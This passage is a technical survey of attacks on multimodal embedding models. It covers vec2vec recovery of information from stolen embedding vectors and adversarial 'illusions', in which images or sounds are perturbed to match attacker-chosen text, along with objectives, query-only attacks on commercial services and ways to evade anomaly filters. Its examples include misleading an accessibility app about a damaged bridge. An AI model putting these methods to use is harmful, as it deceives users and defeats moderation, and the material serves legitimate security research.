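The text encoder learns to give matching embeddings to two texts about the same thing. A language model produces these texts by reading a sentence and writing a new description of the scene it implies. Details that the sentence leaves open, such as colours, vary between versions, so the encoder learns to ignore them. The researchers tried several rewriting instructions and kept the one that produced the text encoder best aligned with the frozen encoder. They then used ten pairs to fit a linear map between the two embedding spaces. To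 answer a question about a simulation, the system finds the five text descriptions nearest to the simulation and passes them to a language model with the question.

The text encoder, which has 109 million parameters and was trained on sentences from Wikipedia, reached a mutual k-NN score of 0.188 with DINOv2. The best of 30 language models with up to 284 billion parameters reached 0.169. A model's training data can therefore matter more than its size, though a score of 0.188 means that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared.

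On open questions about simulations, the system scored 66.2, while the best image-reading language model fine-tuned on the same ten pairs scored 51.3. Replacing the nearest descriptions with random ones lowered the score to 36.4, so the retrieved text carries information about the simulation. Existing models performed better on photographs and sounds, which they already handle. The system also relies on some paired data, using ten pairs to fit the map and a few hundred more to help choose the rewriting instruction and other settings.

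### What leaked vectors reveal

Companies store embeddings in vector databases, and a thief who copies a database may not know which encoder produced the embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this offers little protection for text. Its method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder the thief does have. It needs only the vectors and a general idea of the content, such as that it is English text, and works without the original texts or access to the unknown encoder.

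Small networks carry vectors from each space into a common one and out again. Their training combines several requirements:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that enters the common space and returns to its own space must come back nearly unchanged, as must one translated into the other space and back.
- Two vectors must be about as similar after translation as before.

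Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million vectors from each of two encoders, with different texts used for each encoder. When the encoders were built on different base networks, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector in 82 to 100% of cases. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, the figure ranged from 1 to 60%.

The translations still revealed something about those records. The researchers picked the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were closest to each translated vector. When the two encoders had different base networks, at least one of the ten was correct for 9 to 36% of records, compared with 3 to 20% without translation and at least 76% for someone with the right encoder. The researchers also turned translated vectors back into text. For the best combination of encoders, GPT-4o judged that this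 text revealed information about 80% of 50 company emails. The text was rough but included some names, dates and financial details.

The attack needs a fairly large leak. In one test, 50,000 stolen vectors gave 81% correct matches, while 10,000 gave only 1%. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. An attacker without paired data would struggle to tell which run was best. When the GeoWarP team averaged over runs instead, vec2vec had a mean FOSCTTM (lower is better) of 0.41 on ten combinations of text encoders, not far from the chance level of 0.5. Newer methods have largely solved this problem. On the same test, the linear method *mini-vec2vec* (2025) averaged 0.0003, and GeoWarP did better still.

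Results across modalities are much weaker. Jha and colleagues translated between text encoders and CLIP with up to 72% correct matches, but that test gave CLIP only text. In the GeoWarP team's tests between images and captions, vec2vec generally performed close to chance. GeoWarP can translate image vectors into a text space without pairs, which the GeoWarP paper presents as a way to connect models, not as an attack. With GeoWarP's current accuracy, a thief might learn that a stolen vector came from a street scene or a picture of food, but could rarely identify the right caption.

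A shared embedding space makes it possible to compare items from different modalities without translating between them. A thief who knows that a stolen image embedding came from ImageBind, and has a copy of the model, can compare that embedding with the embedding of any sentence or sound.

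## How can an image be made to carry another meaning in the shared space?

At the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, Zhang and colleagues presented adversarial illusions, which are images altered slightly so that their embeddings lie next to that of an unrelated sentence. In one example, an altered Magritte painting of an apple matches the sentence "Everything we see hides another thing". A viewer still sees an apple, but software that works from the embedding treats the picture as if it meant the sentence.

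### The attacker's objective

The attacker chooses an image x and a target sentence y, then looks for a change δ to the image that solves

minimise 1 − cos(f_image(x + δ), f_text(y)), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

- f_image and f_text are the model's image and text encoders, which stay as they are.
- δ_i is the change to colour value number i.
- ε is the perturbation budget, such as 16/255.

The attacker minimises a quantity that reaches 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Small changes to each colour value are enough because an image contains so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 colour values. Nobody would notice a shift of one step in each, but the attacker chooses the direction of every shift so that their effects on the embedding add up.

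Earlier attacks on contrastive encoders mostly pushed an embedding away from its original position, without controlling where it ended up. Here the attacker chooses the destination, and the formula contains only the two encoders. A search engine, captioner or image generator that receives the embedding gets no other information about the picture, so the attacker doesn't need to know which system will use it, and that system may not even exist yet.

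The attack also works on applications that don't accept text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility app that describes images aloud. An attacker could alter an image so that its embedding is close to that of any chosen sentence, and the app would describe the image accordingly. The same technique could get a dangerous image past a moderation filter or make the filter flag a harmless one.

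### Closer than an honest match

To test the attack, Zhang and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and gave each a randomly chosen false label as its target. The table shows how closely the images matched the labels in ImageBind and AudioCLIP, with percentages for how often the model ranked the given label first.

| Image and label | ImageBind cosine | Ranked first | AudioCLIP cosine | Ranked first |
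|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered, false label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Budget 1/255, false label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Budget 4/255, false label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Budget 16/255, false label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

Changing each colour value by at most one step (1/255) makes the false label match about twice as well as a true label normally does. At 16/255, the average similarity is 0.96, far outside the range for correctly labelled pairs, whose standard deviation is 0.05. ImageBind also assigns the attacker's label to altered images more reliably than it assigns the right label to unaltered photographs. Both models were trained on paired images and text, so these results don't depend on emergent alignment.

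An attacker's image can be closer to a caption than a picture that truly matches it, because contrastive training only requires true matches to be closer than the alternatives, which can still leave them far apart. In the artificial example used earlier to explain emergent alignment, a caption's embedding consists of 0.3 of a concept direction and 0.954 of an offset that all texts share. An ordinary image's embedding has none of the text offset, so its cosine with the caption is at most 0.3, however well the image shows the concept. An attacker can exceed this limit by altering an image so that its embedding also includes the text offset.

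An illusion that matches a caption this well can't also be close to typical honest images of the same subject in the embedding space. Its cosine of 0.96 with the caption corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees, while the average of 0.29 for honest images corresponds to about 73 degrees. By the triangle inequality, the illusion is at least 56 degrees from a typical honest image, a cosine of at most 0.56. At the smallest budget, an illusion with a cosine of 0.57 to the caption could still be very close to honest images. Distance from honest images matters for systems that generate pictures or text from the embedding.

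### What generators make of an illusion

BindDiffusion is an image generator that accepts ImageBind embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues gave it embeddings of illusions made at 16/255, a separate image classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the generated pictures. The label was among the classifier's first five choices for 92%. With embeddings of unaltered photographs, only 42% of the generated pictures got the photograph's true label, and 64% had it among the first five. The generator therefore reproduced the false meaning more reliably than the true one. (The team write that they tested only photographs from which the generator produced correctly classified pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the 42%.)

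The classifier doesn't use ImageBind. When given the perturbed photographs directly, it assigned the original label to 77% of them, compared with 85% before the perturbation, and the attacker's label to none. An illusion may therefore fail against a system with its own unrelated encoder, though this test covered only one classifier.

To test generated text, the researchers used PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind embeddings. They perturbed thermal images of street scenes to match the sentence "A criminal with a gun" and prompted PandaGPT to describe each one. GPT-4o judged that 68% of the answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered images. This test is narrower than the one with generated pictures. It used a single target sentence, and the scoring covered danger in general, not a criminal or a gun specifically. PandaGPT also handles thermal embeddings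 poorly, so the researchers encoded the images with ImageBind's ordinary image encoder.

### How much access the attacker needs

All these results assume that the attacker has a copy of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues consider four levels of access:

- **White-box access.** The attacker has the encoder itself, as anyone can with an open model such as ImageBind.
- **Transfer.** The attacker has copies of other encoders, called surrogates, and hopes that an image made with them will also fool the target.
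- **Query access.** The attacker can send images to the target and see the embeddings it returns, like any customer of a commercial service.
- **Hybrid access.** The attacker has surrogates and can also query the target.

Transfer depends on how closely the surrogate is related to the target. The tests used two kinds of image encoder, vision transformers (ViT) and an older design called ResNet-50. ImageBind builds on a ViT version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP on a ResNet version. The table shows how often illusions made with the encoder on the left fooled each target at a budget of 16/255.

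| Made with | ImageBind (ViT) | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP (ResNet) | OpenCLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The perfect transfer from OpenCLIP to ImageBind is less impressive because ImageBind uses OpenCLIP's image encoder. Almost nothing transferred between the two designs when the attack used a single surrogate.

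An image made with both OpenCLIP models together fooled all four targets, but two of those targets were the OpenCLIP models themselves, and each of the other two was closely related to one of them. This shows that one image can carry the same false meaning in several embedding spaces, but not that it would work in an unrelated one. The 90% for AudioCLIP also comes from a partly trained version of the model, released for compatibility with CLIP. Illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version.

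An attacker with only query access has to search by trial and error, because they can't calculate how each colour value affects the embedding. The search took an average of 18,942 queries per image for ImageBind, with a 98% success rate, and 4,112 for AudioCLIP, with a 100% success rate. It stopped as soon as the false label ranked first, so the illusions were much weaker than those made with a copy of the encoder. On ImageBind, their average cosine similarity to their targets was 0.26, slightly lower than for a genuine match.

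That was enough to fool a classifier but not a generator. None of the pictures BindDiffusion made from these embeddings got the attacker's label. When the researchers allowed the search 100,000 queries per image, the average cosine similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures got the label.

### Amazon's Titan and newer commercial systems

Titan is a commercial embedding service from Amazon that customers can query but can't inspect. An attack that used only queries fooled it in 30% of cases. With the hybrid method, Zhang and colleagues started from images made with open encoders instead of from unaltered photographs. Only 3% of these images fooled Titan at first, but further queries raised the success rate to 42%. At Amazon's prices at the time, the queries cost little more than a dollar per image.

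These tests used only 50 images, so the two rates correspond to about 15 and 21 successes, and chance could explain part of the warm start's benefit. The illusions were also weaker than genuine matches, with an average cosine similarity of 0.42 compared with 0.47. The team suspect that Titan is partly based on CLIP, but add that the method may also work on unrelated models.

All of these tests used models released in 2023 or earlier. Titan remained in use, and *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested it as an example of a deployed service, but with ordinary changes to images, not attacks. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attacked proprietary embedding services, but with planted text instead of perturbed images. Neither paper measured how well newer commercial services would resist an illusion.

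Tests on commercial chat models give some indirect evidence. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used only public encoders to make a photograph resemble a chosen target image, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They asked chat models to describe the perturbed photograph and the target, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions at least 0.5 out of 1.

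The attack succeeded in 75% of cases on average across six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In August 2026 Jia and colleagues repeated it on five more recent models and succeeded in 67% of cases, ranging from 56% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Chance can't explain these rates, because the weakest of seven earlier methods succeeded in 0.1% of cases on the same pairs of images.

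Perturbations can reach systems whose encoders the attacker has never seen, despite the nearly empty cells in the transfer table. Jia and colleagues combined several kinds of public encoder and matched parts of the images as well as the whole. Because they tested a chat model rather than an embedding service, their result shows that the model's description changed, but doesn't measure where the image would be placed in a shared space or how it would rank in a search.

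Transfer between individual encoders can still be very poor. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) perturbed images so that a search system would return them for unrelated questions. Images made for one encoder appeared in another encoder's top three results for only 3% of queries. The system added each image's embedding to that of an automatically written caption, which the attacker did not control. This made the attack harder, but it can't be the main reason for the poor transfer, because the same attack turned 78% of the eligible correct answers into wrong ones when the system used the encoder the images were made for.

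### Aiming at a picture instead of a sentence

If an attacker wants to mislead a generator, using text as the target is a drawback because it pulls the image's embedding away from the region where image embeddings normally lie. Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* with CrossFire, a method that turns the target sentence into a picture with an image generator, then perturbs the original image to match that picture.

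The target is the essential difference from an ordinary illusion. CrossFire minimises the squared distance between two embeddings after scaling them, and for vectors u and v of length 1

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so making the distance smaller is the same as making the cosine larger. But a picture is a much closer match for another picture than a sentence is. In ImageBind, a real photograph of a tiger had a cosine of 0.67 with the generated picture and only 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger".

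The table compares the two methods on 100 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255. It shows how often the output of BindDiffusion or PandaGPT matched the target.

| Target and output | Illusion | CrossFire |
|---|---|---|
| "A huge tiger", generated image | 51% | 98% |
| "A huge tiger", generated text | 47% | 87% |
| "A dog is playing ball", generated image | 26% | 56% |
| "A dog is playing ball", generated text | 4% | 14% |

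CrossFire roughly doubles the success rate for the tiger, but neither method is reliable when the target involves two things. The main image tests all targeted the tiger, which may be unusually easy or hard, and the classifier that judged the generated pictures chose from only ten animals. When the downstream system used OpenCLIP instead of ImageBind, CrossFire still succeeded with 92% of the generated images. Dou and colleagues present this as an attack on an unknown encoder, although the two models are closely related.

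As an example of the possible harm, they describe someone who needs more pictures of buses to train a model. If that person downloads a perturbed bus photograph, an image generator may turn it into pictures of tigers, which then enter the training data with the label "bus".

### Aiming at many sentences at once

An ordinary illusion also has a weakness in searches and classification: the attacker has to guess the wording. An image aimed at "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for exactly that query but fell sharply for "A walking elephant". A different team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, developed the Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA) for cases where the attacker knows the subject but not the words. It replaces the single target with a set of likely ones, such as captions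 that contain the word "elephant":

minimise 1 − (1/n) Σ_j cos(f_image(x + δ), f_text(y_j))

The average of these cosines equals the dot product of the image's embedding with the average of the text embeddings, so the image moves towards the middle of the group. Suppose pairs of likely captions have an average cosine of 0.62, close to a value that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured. An image that matched one caption perfectly would have an average cosine of about 0.62 with the others. An image that pointed exactly at the middle would match no caption perfectly, but its average cosine would be √0.62, or about 0.79. Targeting only the most typical caption gave just a modest improvement, because even that caption isn't exactly in the middle.

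Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on wordings the attacker had not used, with a budget of 8/255. The figures are averages over two image collections and three models (ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE).

| Attack | Target | Classified as the target | First result in text-to-image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | One text | 93.2% | 46.5% |
| CrossFire | One generated picture | 35.1% | 0% |
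| PTA | Many likely texts | 98.3% | 77.7% |

Ordinary illusions already did well in classification, probably because different phrases for the same class have similar embeddings. PTA helped most in search, where queries vary more. For ImageBind on COCO, it raised the success rate from 20% to 71%. PTA also helped attackers who could only query the encoder. With 20,000 queries per image, it raised their success rate on the same search test from 12% to 42%.

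CrossFire probably fails the search test because an image that imitates a picture of an elephant can at best match the word "elephant" about as well as a real picture does. In a search, at least one real picture of an elephant will usually rank higher. Illusions and PTA can outrank all the real pictures because they produce embeddings closer to the text than a real picture's.

The PTA study's transfer results don't fit well with those for the original illusions. At 8/255, ordinary illusions made with ImageBind fooled OpenCLIP's ViT model only 29% of the time, compared with 100% at 16/255 in the earlier tests. The smaller budget and unfamiliar wording may explain the lower figure. But the same illusions also fooled the ResNet model 29% of the time, whereas the earlier tests had found no transfer to it. PTA raised the rates to 39% for the ViT and 42% for the ResNet. How well illusions transfer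 between model designs evidently depends on details of the test as well as on the models.

### The price of leaving the image region

PTA can also add a second term to its objective to help keep the perturbed image's embedding from standing out. This term reduces the embedding's average distance to those of ordinary pictures of the target. A simple filter for unusual embeddings cut the classification success rate of ordinary illusions from 93% to 20%, while PTA with the second term still reached 84%. The rate for CrossFire, which works only with image embeddings, fell only from 35% to 31%.

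The two aims conflict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that, if an attacker could place an embedding anywhere, the smallest average squared distance to the target texts would be

(max{g − √(β − s), 0})² + t

- g is the distance between the centre of the honest images and the centre of the texts, in other words the modality gap.
- β is the largest average squared distance from the honest images that the attacker is willing to risk.
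- s and t measure how widely the images and the texts are spread around their centres.

The square root is the furthest the embedding can move from the centre of the images towards the texts. With a gap of 0.8 and a limit of 0.3, the embedding stops 0.5 short of the centre of the texts. A smaller gap would let the attacker get closer to the texts at the same risk of detection. Closing the modality gap, which would help mixed searches, might therefore also make illusions harder to detect. The theorem is only a guide, because a real attacker can move the embedding only by making small changes to pixels.

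Keeping the perturbed image's embedding near those of other images can also make an attack more effective. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) adds a different term to the ordinary objective, which penalises the perturbed image for moving towards the texts along the line between the centres of the image and text embeddings. The paper compares the two objectives on ImageBind at the same cosine similarity to the target, using a large perturbation budget of 32/255. An attack counted as successful if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, that best fit the generated caption or picture.

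| Cosine with the target | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, ordinary illusion | 22% | 38% | 44% | 48% | 45% |
| Captions, GapAttack | 24% | 47% | 49% | 51% | 56% |
| Images, ordinary illusion | 24% | 57% | 69% | 80% | 81% |
| Images, GapAttack | 30% | 60% | 82% | 84% | 90% |

For ordinary illusions, captioning success peaked at a cosine of 0.6 and then fell slightly. A higher cosine with the target therefore doesn't reliably predict that a captioner will follow the target. PTA's larger set of texts didn't help here either. In tests on OpenCLIP, PTA reached 43% on one captioner, compared with 44% for the ordinary objective and 57% for GapAttack.

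Sawai and Zhou found that staying on the image side helped even when the captioner was trained only on text embeddings, with 72% success compared with 57% on the text side. Training captioners on image embeddings therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, and the reason for it is still unclear.

GapAttack's advantage also doesn't extend to every use of the embedding. When the perturbed images were used as queries to search for real pictures of the target, GapAttack did worse than ordinary illusions at five of nine levels of cosine similarity. At 0.7, it found the right picture 53% of the time, compared with 62% for ordinary illusions. An attacker who doesn't know which system will use the embedding can still choose its meaning, but no single position works best for every system.

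## What does emergent alignment add to the attack surface?

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system. Emergent alignment could enlarge it by making false matches easier to create, since training never tested the link between unpaired modalities. It could also widen the effects of a false match. For example, an altered picture could change the output of software that produces sound. Experiments so far give little reason to think emergent links are easier to attack. The case for wider effects is stronger, although it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

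Which pairs are emergent depends on the model. ImageBind learned about sound entirely from video frames and their soundtracks, so its emergent pair is sound with text. AudioCLIP trained on all three pairings of image, sound and text, so none of its links is emergent. Zhang and colleagues write in general terms that the training data of models like these include no pairs of images and sounds. That is wrong for both models, though they correctly identify ImageBind's emergent pair when they describe their experiments.

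### Altering sounds and thermal images

The two models therefore let us compare an emergent link with a trained one. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 100 AudioSet recordings a random false label, then altered the recordings to match those labels, using the same objective as for images. The budget caps the change to any single value in the audio input. The table shows how often the false label ranked first and its average cosine similarity with the recording.

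| Budget | ImageBind (emergent), success | Cosine | AudioCLIP (trained), success | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 13% | 0.11 | 93% | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 0.28 | 98% | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.78 | 99% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.91 | 99% | 0.41 |

The emergent link was much harder to attack at the smallest budget, but the difference disappeared from 0.05 upwards. The same happened when the targets were full captions from AudioCaps. At a budget of 0.005, the attack succeeded 1% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP, and at 0.05 it succeeded 99% of the time on both.

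However, the cosines climbed to 0.91 on ImageBind, compared with 0.11 for a recording and its true label, while on AudioCLIP they levelled off at about 0.41 however large the budget. Cosines from different models aren't on a common scale, so this doesn't prove that ImageBind's link is weaker. But generators usually need a closer match than classifiers do, and an attacker with a large budget can get a very close match through ImageBind's emergent pair.

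Within ImageBind, thermal images make it possible to compare a trained pair (photographs and text) with an emergent pair (thermal images and text).

| Budget | Photographs, success | Cosine | Thermal images, success | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.09 | 32% | 0.05 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 39% | 0.07 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 87% | 0.17 |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.42 |

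Attacking the emergent pair again required a larger budget. The thermal test has only two labels, "person" and "street", and ImageBind already misclassified 32% of the unaltered images, so the smallest budget raised that share by only 7 points. Thermal images needed a budget of 32/255 to come about as close to a false label as photographs did at 1/255.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Thermal images start out further from the false labels, and they have one channel instead of three, which gives the attacker a third as many values to change. The starting point can't explain much, since the initial cosines differ by 0.04 and the cosines at 8/255 differ by 0.64. The number of channels is a more plausible explanation. So is the encoder, since ImageBind's thermal encoder is far smaller than its image encoder and learned from about 12,000 pairs instead of billions. None of these differences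 depends on whether thermal images and text were ever paired.

### The same budget for two kinds of audio

A more serious flaw in the comparison between ImageBind and AudioCLIP is that the attack budget limits a different quantity in each model. ImageBind's audio encoder takes a spectrogram, so a budget of 0.005 limits changes to the loudness values in it. AudioCLIP takes the raw waveform, a list of readings of the sound wave, and computes the pitches internally, so the same budget limits changes to the height of the wave.

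Suppose a waveform has the usual range of −1 to 1 and contains a very faint tone with an amplitude of 0.0005. A budget of 0.005 lets the attacker raise that amplitude to 0.0055, which is 11 times as high and about 21 decibels louder. In a spectrogram, the same budget lets each entry change by 0.005 units. Even if one unit equaled 40 decibels, the change would be only 0.2 decibels. A small budget therefore allows much larger changes to waveforms than to spectrograms, at least in the quiet parts of a recording, and this alone might explain why AudioCLIP was the first to fail.

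The success rates for ImageBind, however, may be higher than an attacker who can submit only audio files would achieve. An altered waveform is already a sound that the attacker can save and send, but an altered spectrogram may not correspond exactly to any sound. Each column of ImageBind's spectrograms covers 25 milliseconds and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring columns overlap and a real recording can't change one without affecting the next. The attacker would have to find a waveform whose spectrogram comes close enough to the altered one.

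AudioCLIP's training also included the AudioSet class names that served as false labels, but that can't be the main reason for the difference, because AudioCLIP was just as vulnerable with the AudioCaps captions. Training on the class names might still have made its embeddings easier to move from one label to another.

### Two models that treat sound alike

LanguageBind makes a fairer comparison, since it was trained on sound paired with text and, like ImageBind, processes sound with a vision transformer. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked both models with a budget of 2/255. Their attack was untargeted, so it succeeded whenever the right label no longer ranked first, which is easier than making a chosen label rank first.

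| Accuracy under attack | ImageBind (emergent) | LanguageBind (trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Thermal images | 17.5% | 21.3% |

ImageBind did slightly worse on both, but it is also less accurate without an attack. In published tests on ESC-50, it classifies 66.9% of sounds correctly, compared with 91.8% for LanguageBind. Measured roughly against those scores, the attack hurt the two models almost equally, leaving ImageBind with about 10% of its normal accuracy and LanguageBind with about 12%.

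The details of the test affect measured accuracy more than whether the link is emergent or trained. At the same budget, *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) reports 19.5% accuracy for LanguageBind on sounds, almost 9 points more than Liao and colleagues measured for the same model. This gap is larger than the difference between the emergent and the trained link within one study. Lu used a single attack method on a different selection of recordings, while Liao and colleagues combined four methods.

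Liao and colleagues' results for UniBind, a third model of this kind, only partly support their description of non-visual inputs as especially vulnerable. The attack removed all of UniBind's accuracy on 3D point clouds, but it removed less on sounds (89%) and thermal images (78%) than on photographs (95%).

In theory, weak alignment should make attacks somewhat easier. When the right answer leads the wrong ones by a small margin, a small shift in the embedding is enough to overturn it, and emergent margins are often small. But how far an attacker can shift an embedding depends on how sensitive the encoder is to small changes in its input, and contrastive training doesn't limit that sensitivity for any pair of modalities. To separate the effects of margin and sensitivity, researchers could train the same audio encoder twice on the same recordings, once with captions and once without, and attack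 both versions. None of these studies did this, so there is no good evidence yet for or against the claim that weak alignment makes attacks easier.

### The app that speaks

The accessibility app that Zhang and colleagues describe, which turns pictures into speech and doesn't accept text, is a useful test of the claim about reach. Suppose the picture shows a damaged bridge, and an attacker wants the app to tell its user that the bridge is safe. The attack would go as follows:

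1. The attacker writes the sentence "The bridge is safe to cross" and computes its embedding with a copy of the model's text encoder.
2. The attacker alters the picture until its embedding lies close to that of the sentence.
3. The app computes the picture's embedding with its own image encoder and passes it to the part that generates audio.
4. The app produces audio that follows the sentence.

The text encoder is part of the shared model, so the attacker can use it even though the app doesn't. Zhang and colleagues describe this app but didn't build it. Whether the last step works depends on how the app makes its audio.

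If a system that turns images into audio first writes a caption and then reads it aloud, the attack needs only the link between images and text, and emergent alignment plays no part. If the system generates audio directly from the image's embedding, the audio will match the attacker's sentence only if text and audio with the same meaning have similar embeddings. ImageBind was never trained on paired audio and text, so that similarity would have to come from emergent alignment.

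A simpler version of the app, which picks the best of several stored recordings, shows how much agreement the attack needs. Let y be the embedding of the sentence, z that of the altered picture and s that of a recording, all of length 1. With a cosine of 0.96 between picture and sentence, a typical value at a budget of 16/255,

z = 0.96 y + 0.28 w

where w is a direction at right angles to y that the attack happened to leave behind. The picture's score with the recording is then

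z · s = 0.96 (y · s) + 0.28 (w · s)

The first term is close to the sentence's own score for the recording. On AudioCaps, ImageBind scores matching sound-caption pairs 0.19 higher on average than mismatched ones, and the first term preserves 0.18 of that lead. The second term would reverse a lead of that size only if w scored the wrong recording more than 0.65 higher than the right one. Many individual leads are much smaller than 0.19, so some results would change, but the altered picture would mostly rank recordings as the sentence does.

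This also limits the attack. ImageBind ranks the right recording first for only 9.3% of AudioCaps captions, so even a perfect illusion would often lead to a recording other than the one the sentence describes. An attacker can force the picture to match the sentence but can't control how well the sentence matches sounds. When two modalities barely align, as with sound and depth maps, targeting one to influence the other would achieve very little.

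### When the attacker needs emergent alignment

An attacker can avoid this limit by directly targeting an example in the output's modality. To make an image retrieve a certain recording, for instance, the attacker can use that recording as the target. This requires only the image and audio encoders, and it can work even if genuine images and sounds don't match at all. The table compares some routes through ImageBind.

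| Altered input | Target | Output | Link from target to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Sentence | Picture | Text with images (trained) |
| Sound | Sentence | Picture | Text with images (trained) |
| Picture | Sentence | Sound | Text with sound (emergent) |
| Picture | Recording | Sound | None needed |

Emergent alignment therefore matters when the attacker has no suitable example in the output modality, or doesn't know what that modality will be. Zhang and colleagues point out that a suitable example may not exist. Few people can produce a thermal image or a motion recording with a particular false meaning, but almost anyone can write a false sentence. If text aligns with all the other modalities, the attacker can use one sentence in place of an example from any of them.

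Emergent alignment also affects reach indirectly, by giving people a reason to build systems that an attacker could mislead. For example, ImageBind is useful for sorting recordings by written labels only because emergent alignment makes its embeddings of sounds and words match. The attacks themselves succeed because the encoders respond to small changes in the input.

### From a sound to a picture

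An altered sound can change what an image generator produces. Zhang and colleagues took a recording of a barking dog and moved its embedding step by step towards that of a text about a classical concert. A listener still hears a dog. As the cosine similarity between the two embeddings rose, the output of downstream systems changed until they treated the recording as a concert. In other examples, altered sounds led BindDiffusion to generate pictures of the attacker's choice and PandaGPT to describe them.

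This attack goes from sound to text, an emergent pair, but it doesn't need the pair to be well aligned because the attacker forces the sound's embedding close to a text's. The generator then has to turn that embedding into a picture, which depends on the trained link between text and images.

The reliability of such attacks is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues give selected examples for sound and no success rate. The rates they report for generated pictures and text all come from altered images. The generators also handle sound poorly. BindDiffusion often produces bad pictures from unaltered sounds, and PandaGPT, which was fine-tuned only on images and text, sometimes describes a sound as though it were an image. Zhang and colleagues expect better generators to make the attack more effective, which seems likely because a generator that follows genuine embeddings more closely should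 also follow false ones more closely.

### Equal closeness, unequal effects

Zhang and colleagues write that illusions enable "a wholesale compromise of current and future tasks". In a strong sense, this is true only if an embedding close enough to its target misleads every system that uses it. GapAttack, the method that keeps an altered image near other images, is a good test of this because Sawai and Zhou compared systems at equal closeness.

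In mathematical terms, GapAttack solves

maximise cos(z, t) + λ (t − z) · ĝ

- z is the embedding of the altered image and t that of the target text.
- ĝ is a vector of length 1 that points from the centre of the image embeddings to the centre of the text embeddings.
- λ sets the importance of the second term. With λ = 0, the attack is an ordinary illusion.

Because t is fixed, the second term grows as the altered image moves back towards the other images. To choose λ, Sawai and Zhou altered images until their cosine with the target was 0.5, then looked for the value at which these images lay, on average, as far along ĝ as unaltered ones. This gave λ = 0.5 for OpenCLIP and 0.4 for ImageBind. The attacker needs only a copy of the encoder and some ordinary images and texts.

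With the cosine held at 0.5, the success rates on ImageBind were:

| Downstream system | Ordinary illusion | GapAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Image generator | 69% | 82% |
| Captioner | 44% | 49% |
| Search for a real picture | 44% | 45% |

A false match that always fooled the classifier failed more than half the time with the captioner. The real difference is probably larger, because the classifier had to rank the target first among 1,000 classes, while a caption counted as a success if the target was among the ten classes that fit it best.

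The direction of the extra term matters as well. When Sawai and Zhou replaced ĝ with a random direction on OpenCLIP, success with one captioner fell from 57% to 37%, below the 44% achieved by an ordinary illusion. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 also worsened results, so pushing the embedding further towards the images isn't always better.

On ImageBind, captioning success dipped from 48% to 45% at high closeness. That is a difference of three captions out of 100 and could be chance, although Sawai and Zhou also found that success didn't rise steadily with closeness for two captioners based on OpenCLIP. The differences between systems are much larger and are better evidence that closeness alone doesn't determine reach.

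These results concern altered images aimed at text, and both models were trained on image-text pairs. For ImageBind, Sawai and Zhou used sounds to define the direction ĝ, which runs from the centre of the images to the midpoint between the centres of text and audio, but they did not alter any sounds. A sound starts from a different region of the space, and an image generator might respond best to an altered sound near the images, near the texts or somewhere else. The effect of position is therefore largely unmeasured for emergent pairs, where the claim about reach most depends on it.

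### Is the shared space itself to blame?

One can object that it makes no difference to an attack whether an alignment is emergent. The attacker needs only encoders that map into one space and software that trusts the resulting embeddings. Zhang and colleagues say their attacks do not depend on whether training taught an alignment directly.

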